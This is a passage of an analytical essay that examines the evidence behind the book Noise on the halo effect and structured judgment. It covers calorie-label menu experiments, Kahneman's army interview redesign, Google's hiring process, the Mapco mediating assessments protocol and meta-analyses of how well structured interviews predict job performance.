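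None of these figures isolates a halo effect, so they don't show how much noise it causes. They give some reason to doubt that the claims adjusters illustrate a major source of noise, since chance differences in order contribute to occasion noise, and Kahneman and his coauthors tentatively conclude that stable pattern noise is the largest component. But this evidence is weak, because a face shows all its features at once, and a study that gives every judge the same written case removes the differences in order to which chapter 13 attributes the noise. If the judges see the same document again a week later, any effect of the order will recur and look like stable pattern noise. To measure the halo effect's share, researchers would have to vary the order of the facts between judges and between occasions.

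### Calories on the left

Apart from the cards, the only experiment that chapter 13 offers in support of excessive coherence is about restaurant menus. In *Don't Count Calorie Labeling Out*, Dallas, Liu and Ubel (2019) proposed that calorie counts have little effect on Americans because they usually come after the name of the food, when the diner has already reacted to it. In a field experiment with 149 diners, those whose menus had the counts to the left of the food names ordered 655 calories on average. Those with the counts on the right ordered 865, and those with no counts ordered 914. The pattern reversed among 252 Hebrew speakers, who read from right to left. They ordered 1,309 calories with the counts on the right and 1,428 with the counts on the left. Four more experiments also favoured putting the counts on the left for English readers.

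Six successes in six experiments may be too many. Francis and Thunell (2020), in *Excess success in "Don't count calorie labeling out*", took the reported effects at face value and estimated that each experiment had between a 36 and a 57 per cent chance of succeeding, and that all six had a 1.4 per cent chance of succeeding together. They suspected unreported failures or selective analysis, though they could not tell which, and advised scientists to ignore the findings. They also noticed that calorie counts on the right tended to be next to the prices, where they may have been harder to pick out. These problems make the experiments poor evidence that order has an effect, though they don't show that it has none. The critique came out the year before *Noise*, which calls the study "revealing".

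Studies also disagree on whether seeing calorie counts earlier leads people to order fewer calories. In an earlier poster with the same title, Dallas, Liu and Ubel (2016) asked 458 online participants whether the calorie count was the first thing they saw, and concluded that seeing it earlier explained the lower-calorie orders. Robertson and Lunn (2020), in *The Effect of Spatial Location of Calorie Information on Choice*, used an eye-tracker while 142 people in Dublin ordered a real lunch. All but one were unaware that the order was part of the study. People saw counts to the left of the price after a median of 4.8 seconds, compared with 18.5 seconds for counts to the right. Yet people with counts on the right ordered 163 fewer calories than people with no counts, while counts on the left made little difference. Robertson and Lunn concluded that this clearly rejected the idea that earlier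 information has more influence.

I would not go quite that far on their behalf. Both positions came after the name of the food, so diners could have thought "delicious" before they reached either. No direct replication settles the matter, and the claim is still made despite the criticism. Bailey, Park and colleagues (2026) write in *Eyes on the Fries* that calorie labels work better when their position follows the direction of reading, but their experiment did not test this.

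Even if the effect is real, it illustrates only part of the argument in *Noise*. English readers with the same menu read the calories and the food in the same order, so the menu should push most of them the same way, as good looks do with recruiters. It would not make them disagree with each other the way the claims adjusters do. A lunch choice also has no true value to compare it with, so strictly speaking the error equation doesn't apply.

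## Separate ratings first, overall judgment last

Kahneman tried to control the halo effect long before he wrote about it. In 1955, when he was a 21-year-old lieutenant with a psychology degree, the Israeli army told him to redesign the interview it used to judge recruits' fitness for combat. Interviewers had been talking to each recruit for fifteen to twenty minutes on a range of topics and forming a general impression of how well he would do. Follow-ups had shown that these impressions were almost useless for predicting how recruits actually did.

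Kahneman had just read a book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued that simple statistical rules predict better than experts' intuition. He chose six traits, including responsibility, sociability and "masculine pride", and wrote factual questions for each, such as how many jobs the recruit had held and how often he saw his friends. The interviewers had to take the traits in a fixed order and score each from 1 to 5 before going on to the next. A formula would then combine the scores. The interviewers nearly mutinied, and one complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. So he let them finish by closing their eyes, imagining the recruit as a soldier and giving him an overall score.

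After several hundred interviews, Kahneman compared the scores with evaluations from the soldiers' commanding officers. The sum of the six ratings predicted performance much better than the old impressions, though far from perfectly. To his surprise, the closed-eyes score did just as well as the sum. He gave the two equal weight in the formula. The unit was still asking interviewers to close their eyes when he visited some forty-five years later.

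Kahneman and Sibony later wrote with Dan Lovallo, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), that the two scores together predicted performance best. The second score added more if it was less correlated with the first. If each score has a correlation of r with performance and the two have a correlation of c with each other, their average has a correlation of r√(2/(1 + c)) with performance. With r = .30, that is .35 if c is .5 but only .32 if c is .8. An interviewer who has just written down six ratings will probably give an overall score much like them, so the gain may have been small, but neither account gives figures.

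The 2019 article concludes that delaying the overall evaluation makes intuition much more accurate. The army's experience doesn't quite show this, because the old interviewers presumably also gave their verdict at the end. Kahneman had also changed the questions as well as the scoring, and better questions could explain why the new intuitions were more accurate than the old ones.

His fixed order also left part of the halo effect in place. Later answers couldn't change an earlier score, but a good early impression could still raise later scores, and that influence would start with the same trait for every recruit.

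### Google's four assessments

*Noise* describes three principles of structured judgment and illustrates them with Google's hiring process. Laszlo Bock, Google's former head of personnel operations, reported that an audit had found "zero relationship" between interview scores and later performance. Some candidates had sat through 25 interviews. Google cut the number to four, because further interviews added almost nothing, and made interviewers rate each candidate before talking to one another.

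The first principle is decomposition, which means breaking the decision into separate ratings of its different aspects, called mediating assessments. Google uses four: general cognitive ability, leadership, knowledge relevant to the role, and cultural fit, which it calls "googleyness". These do not include good looks or exciting hobbies. Decomposition also helps with the kind of halo in the story of Joan, where liking a person takes the place of missing evidence. An interviewer who has to rate a candidate's leadership is more likely to notice having heard nothing about it.

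Independence means collecting the evidence for each assessment separately, so that an impression of one quality doesn't change how the interviewer interprets evidence about another. *Noise* describes how one of its authors and a colleague both interviewed a finance chief who had left his last job after a few months over a "strategic disagreement with the CEO". The interviewer who already liked him took this as a sign of integrity and courage, while the one who didn't took it as a sign of inflexibility. Google's interviewers ask set questions about past behaviour and score the answers against examples of average, good and great answers, which leaves less room for an earlier impression to affect the score.

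With delayed holistic judgment, nobody forms an overall view until the ratings are complete. This keeps an early verdict from influencing what evidence people look for. In traditional interviews, interviewers who form a good first impression of a candidate ask fewer questions and spend more of the time selling the company. At Google, a committee with the complete file makes the final decision, using the interviewers' average score as its anchor.

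Having four interviewers reduces noise but doesn't correct a halo effect that all four share. Each interviewer also scores several assessments, so an impressive answer about leadership can still raise the score for knowledge. "Googleyness" sounds vague enough that interviewers could score it by how much they like the candidate, unless the scoring examples are very specific.

### Mapco considers a purchase

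The mediating assessments protocol, or MAP, applies these principles to decisions such as acquisitions. *Noise* explains it with a fictitious firm, Mapco, that is considering buying a competitor, Roadco. A board would normally read a report on the deal and form an overall picture while discussing it. Mapco's chief executive instead asks a board committee to decide beforehand which aspects of the deal matter. The committee chooses seven, including the financial model, the quality of Roadco's managers and the likelihood of achieving the expected synergies. Every relevant fact should affect the assessment of at least one aspect, and preferably only one.

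The head of the deal team gives the assessments to different analysts and tells them to work independently. He is short of staff, so one analyst takes two assessments that are as different as possible and finishes the first before starting the second. He also worries that analysts who have studied Roadco's recent results will judge its managers by those results, so he asks an outside personnel expert for an opinion on the managers. Where they can, the analysts start from comparable cases. For example, they estimate the chance of regulatory approval from the share of similar deals that regulators have approved. Each chapter of their report ends with a rating but includes any facts that conflict with it.

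The board then takes the chapters one at a time. Members enter a private rating in a phone app, see how the ratings are spread without seeing who gave them, discuss the topic and rate it again. Only when they have the average ratings for all seven topics in front of them do they debate whether to buy Roadco. The protocol has six steps:

1. Break the decision into mediating assessments at the start. For recurring decisions, do this only once.
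2. Base each assessment on a comparison with similar cases wherever possible.
3. Keep the assessments as independent of one another as possible during the analysis.
4. Review each assessment separately in the decision meeting.
5. On each one, have the participants rate individually, then discuss, then rate again.
6. Delay intuition until the final decision, but don't ban it.

Some halo effect could remain despite these steps. The members know the deal team's proposed rating before they enter their own, so even their private ratings may share its errors. The same people rate all seven topics, and many of them know the industry and already have a view of Roadco. They also rate how strongly the evidence on each topic supports or weighs against the deal, which keeps the final decision in everyone's mind. It might be safer to ask, for example, how good the managers are, without reference to the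 deal.

The 2019 article describes a case closer to Kahneman's exam marking, at a venture capital firm it calls VC Co. Investors impressed by a product demonstration might be tempted to rate the management team highly too. Under the protocol, they judge the two separately. They also give numbers instead of descriptions, because readers could take a word like "strong" as praise or as a hint of doubt, depending on what they already thought of the company. They rate founders on one quality at a time by comparing them with dozens of other founders they have met.

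In *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022) tested a very simple version of that kind of comparison. They asked 200 online workers to sort applicants' scores into five bands according to where each would fall among 1,000 applicants. Workers who saw 20 scores were off by an average of 0.84 bands, and those who saw five were off by 1.14. The experiment didn't test whether hiding an applicant's other qualities reduces bias, a question that matters more for the halo effect.

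Their mathematical model also shows that having each evaluator rate a different quality can backfire. Suppose that each applicant is as good at one quality as at the other, and that one of two evaluators gives zero to everyone from a disadvantaged group, which makes up half the pool. If each evaluator rates half the applicants on both qualities, the best applicant loses unfairly a quarter of the time, when he belongs to the group and draws the biased evaluator. If each evaluator instead rates one quality for all the applicants, everyone in the group loses half their marks, and the group's best member wins only if he is more than twice as good as the best applicant outside it. Rating the qualities separately is then better only if the chance of that is above one in four.

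Lovallo and his co-authors recommend taking make-or-break assessments first, such as whether a new technology will work. This saves time if the answer is no, but if it is yes, the board begins the other assessments with a favourable impression, which the protocol is supposed to prevent.

### Why not just add up the ratings?

One of Mapco's directors suggests taking a straight average of the seven ratings. The chief executive refuses, although *Noise* accepts that combining information with a formula usually gives better predictions than combining the same information intuitively. Neumann (2021) cites an estimate that a decision rule can raise the accuracy of predictions of human performance by 50 per cent. *Noise* argues for an exception here because executives reject rules that limit their discretion, they change the ratings to get the result they want when they know a formula will decide,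 and a formula can't take account of decisive facts nobody expected.

There is good evidence that people dislike formulas. In *The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures*, Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2021) had students predict applicants' first-year grades from their school grades, admission tests and personal statements. The students were more willing to use methods that left them some say than an optimal formula they couldn't change, but the formula always predicted better than they did. Letting the board decide intuitively probably makes its decisions somewhat less accurate, so it is worthwhile only if the directors would otherwise refuse to use any structure. They might accept a formula if they could choose the weights before seeing any ratings.

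The argument about gaming is weaker, because a director who wants a particular result can get it even more easily in a free vote. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) tested whether people like overall ratings because they make it easier to slip in appealing but illegitimate criteria. Participants evaluating job applicants generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant information when they gave separate ratings.

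Unexpected facts are the best reason for keeping some discretion. Psychologists call them "broken legs", after Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema but doesn't account for his having just broken his leg. But in 2011 Kahneman was more worried about people who make up such exceptions. He advised readers who were hiring a salesperson to score six traits, add up the scores and hire whoever came top, even if they liked someone else better. He told them not to close their eyes and to resist the wish to "invent broken legs". *Noise* assumes that directors looking at a favourable set of ratings will need strong reasons to vote against the deal. That is plausible, but the protocol doesn't require them to write those reasons down.

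Mapco could have copied the army's compromise formula. Each director would give the deal an overall score after seeing all the ratings, and that score would count for half of the result. Intuition could then influence the result but not override everything else.

### How much better are structured interviews?

Most of the protocol's scientific support comes from research on hiring. *Noise* reports that ratings from structured interviews have a correlation of .44 to .57 with job performance, and those from unstructured interviews .20 to .33. It also converts these correlations into the chance that the candidate who did better in the interview will do better in the job, which is 65 to 69 per cent for structured interviews and 56 to 61 per cent for unstructured ones. For a correlation r, this chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π if both measures follow a normal distribution.

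Some of these figures are old. A 1994 analysis described by Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) gave .44 for structured interviews (from 106 correlations covering 12,847 people) and .33 for unstructured ones. In 2022, the year after *Noise* came out, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that such estimates were often too high because of a statistical correction.

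The correction deals with a real problem. If a company hires only people who interview well, its employees differ less in interview skill than the applicants did, which lowers the correlation between interview scores and performance. Researchers can estimate the correlation among all applicants as

ru/√(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among employees and u is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the employees'. If r is .30 and u is 1.5, the corrected figure is about .43. But in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett and colleagues point out that about 80 per cent of the studies tested people who already had the job. Their employers had almost never chosen them by the interview under study, so the range had probably narrowed very little, and .30 would have been nearly right.

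Without the excess correction, and with some newer data, the estimate for structured interviews falls from .51 to .42, and for unstructured interviews from .38 to .19. By the formula above, these correspond to chances of about 64 and 56 per cent. So structured interviews predict less well than *Noise* suggests, but their advantage over unstructured ones has grown from .13 to .23. Structured interviews now have the highest average of the selection methods that Sackett and colleagues compared.

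Other researchers have disputed the new method. Oh and colleagues thought Sackett's group was advising against any correction of studies of existing employees. Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that it favours correction when researchers have the information to do it properly, but that the original studies often don't report how the employees were chosen. Some of the true correlations may therefore be higher than the new estimates.

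The correlations for structured interviews also vary a lot between settings, so an interview that is called structured isn't necessarily a good one. The standard deviation is .19, which means we would expect a correlation below .18 in about one setting in ten. That is worse than the average unstructured interview.

We also can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement comes from reducing the halo effect. Structured interviews usually change both the questions and the scoring, as Kahneman's did. They may also measure different qualities than unstructured interviews do. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023), a commentary on the new estimates, stresses the distinction between a method and what it measures. An interview that asks about relevant experience could predict better than a friendly chat even if the halo effect were equally strong in both.

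### Separate ratings of the same thing

A more direct test keeps the material the same and changes only how people rate it. The US National Institutes of Health had refused to adopt separate ratings for research proposals because nobody had compared them with overall ratings on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, therefore asked people at scientific conventions to rate talks either with one overall score or on five separate criteria. In four of the six sessions, raters agreed with each other more when they used separate criteria, and three of those differences were statistically significant. A second experiment, with posters, found a difference in the same direction but was inconclusive.

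This counts somewhat against Asch's suggestion that judges might agree more if they saw traits in relation to one another. But agreement could have improved without a weaker halo, because averaging five ratings cancels some of a rater's random error even if each rating influences the next. Raters who agree more also aren't necessarily more accurate.

In their 2010 experiments, Arkes and colleagues compared separate and overall ratings of colleges as well as job applicants. The combined separate ratings followed the colleges' four listed characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did, as expected, since participants had rated those characteristics and the researchers had added up the ratings. A better test was whether the ratings matched participants' choices when they compared two colleges at a time. In one experiment, separate ratings did better on this test with 10 colleges but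 not with 60. Participants in all three experiments still preferred to give overall ratings.

Separate ratings might also help because they are easier to give. *Asking for Less and Getting More* (2018), a study of assessment in medical education, concludes that asking raters to watch for fewer things at once may work better because it keeps them from dividing their attention too much. If so, giving each Mapco analyst one topic could be useful even if there were no halo effect.

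### Are options really like candidates?

None of this research tested the protocol as a whole. In 2019 Lovallo and his co-authors had only reports from users, and wrote that "quantitative effects will take years to assess." People at VC Co. said that the new process saved time, and thought it had led to distinctly better decisions on several investments. Two years later, *Noise* still relied on its authors' experience with companies and government agencies. No controlled trial of the protocol seems to have appeared since.

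The investors' reports are weak evidence because they knew which decisions they had made with the protocol and had put work into adopting it. A good investment can also follow a bad decision process, particularly in venture capital, where luck matters a lot.

In *Noise*, Mapco's chief executive argues that "options are like candidates", so a method that works for hiring should work for acquisitions. The comparison is reasonable for the halo effect, since directors can be as charmed by a company as by a person. But an employer who interviews hundreds of people for similar jobs can learn which qualities predict success and drop the questions that don't work. Mapco's committee had to invent its seven assessments for a single deal. If it left out something important, or if two assessments largely measured the same thing, careful separate ratings wouldn't correct the mistake.

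VC Co. makes many similar investments and can use the same criteria for each. It could test the protocol by applying it to a random selection of proposals and comparing their returns with those of the other proposals several years later. A company that makes one large acquisition can't run this test, and will never find out how the deal it rejected would have gone.
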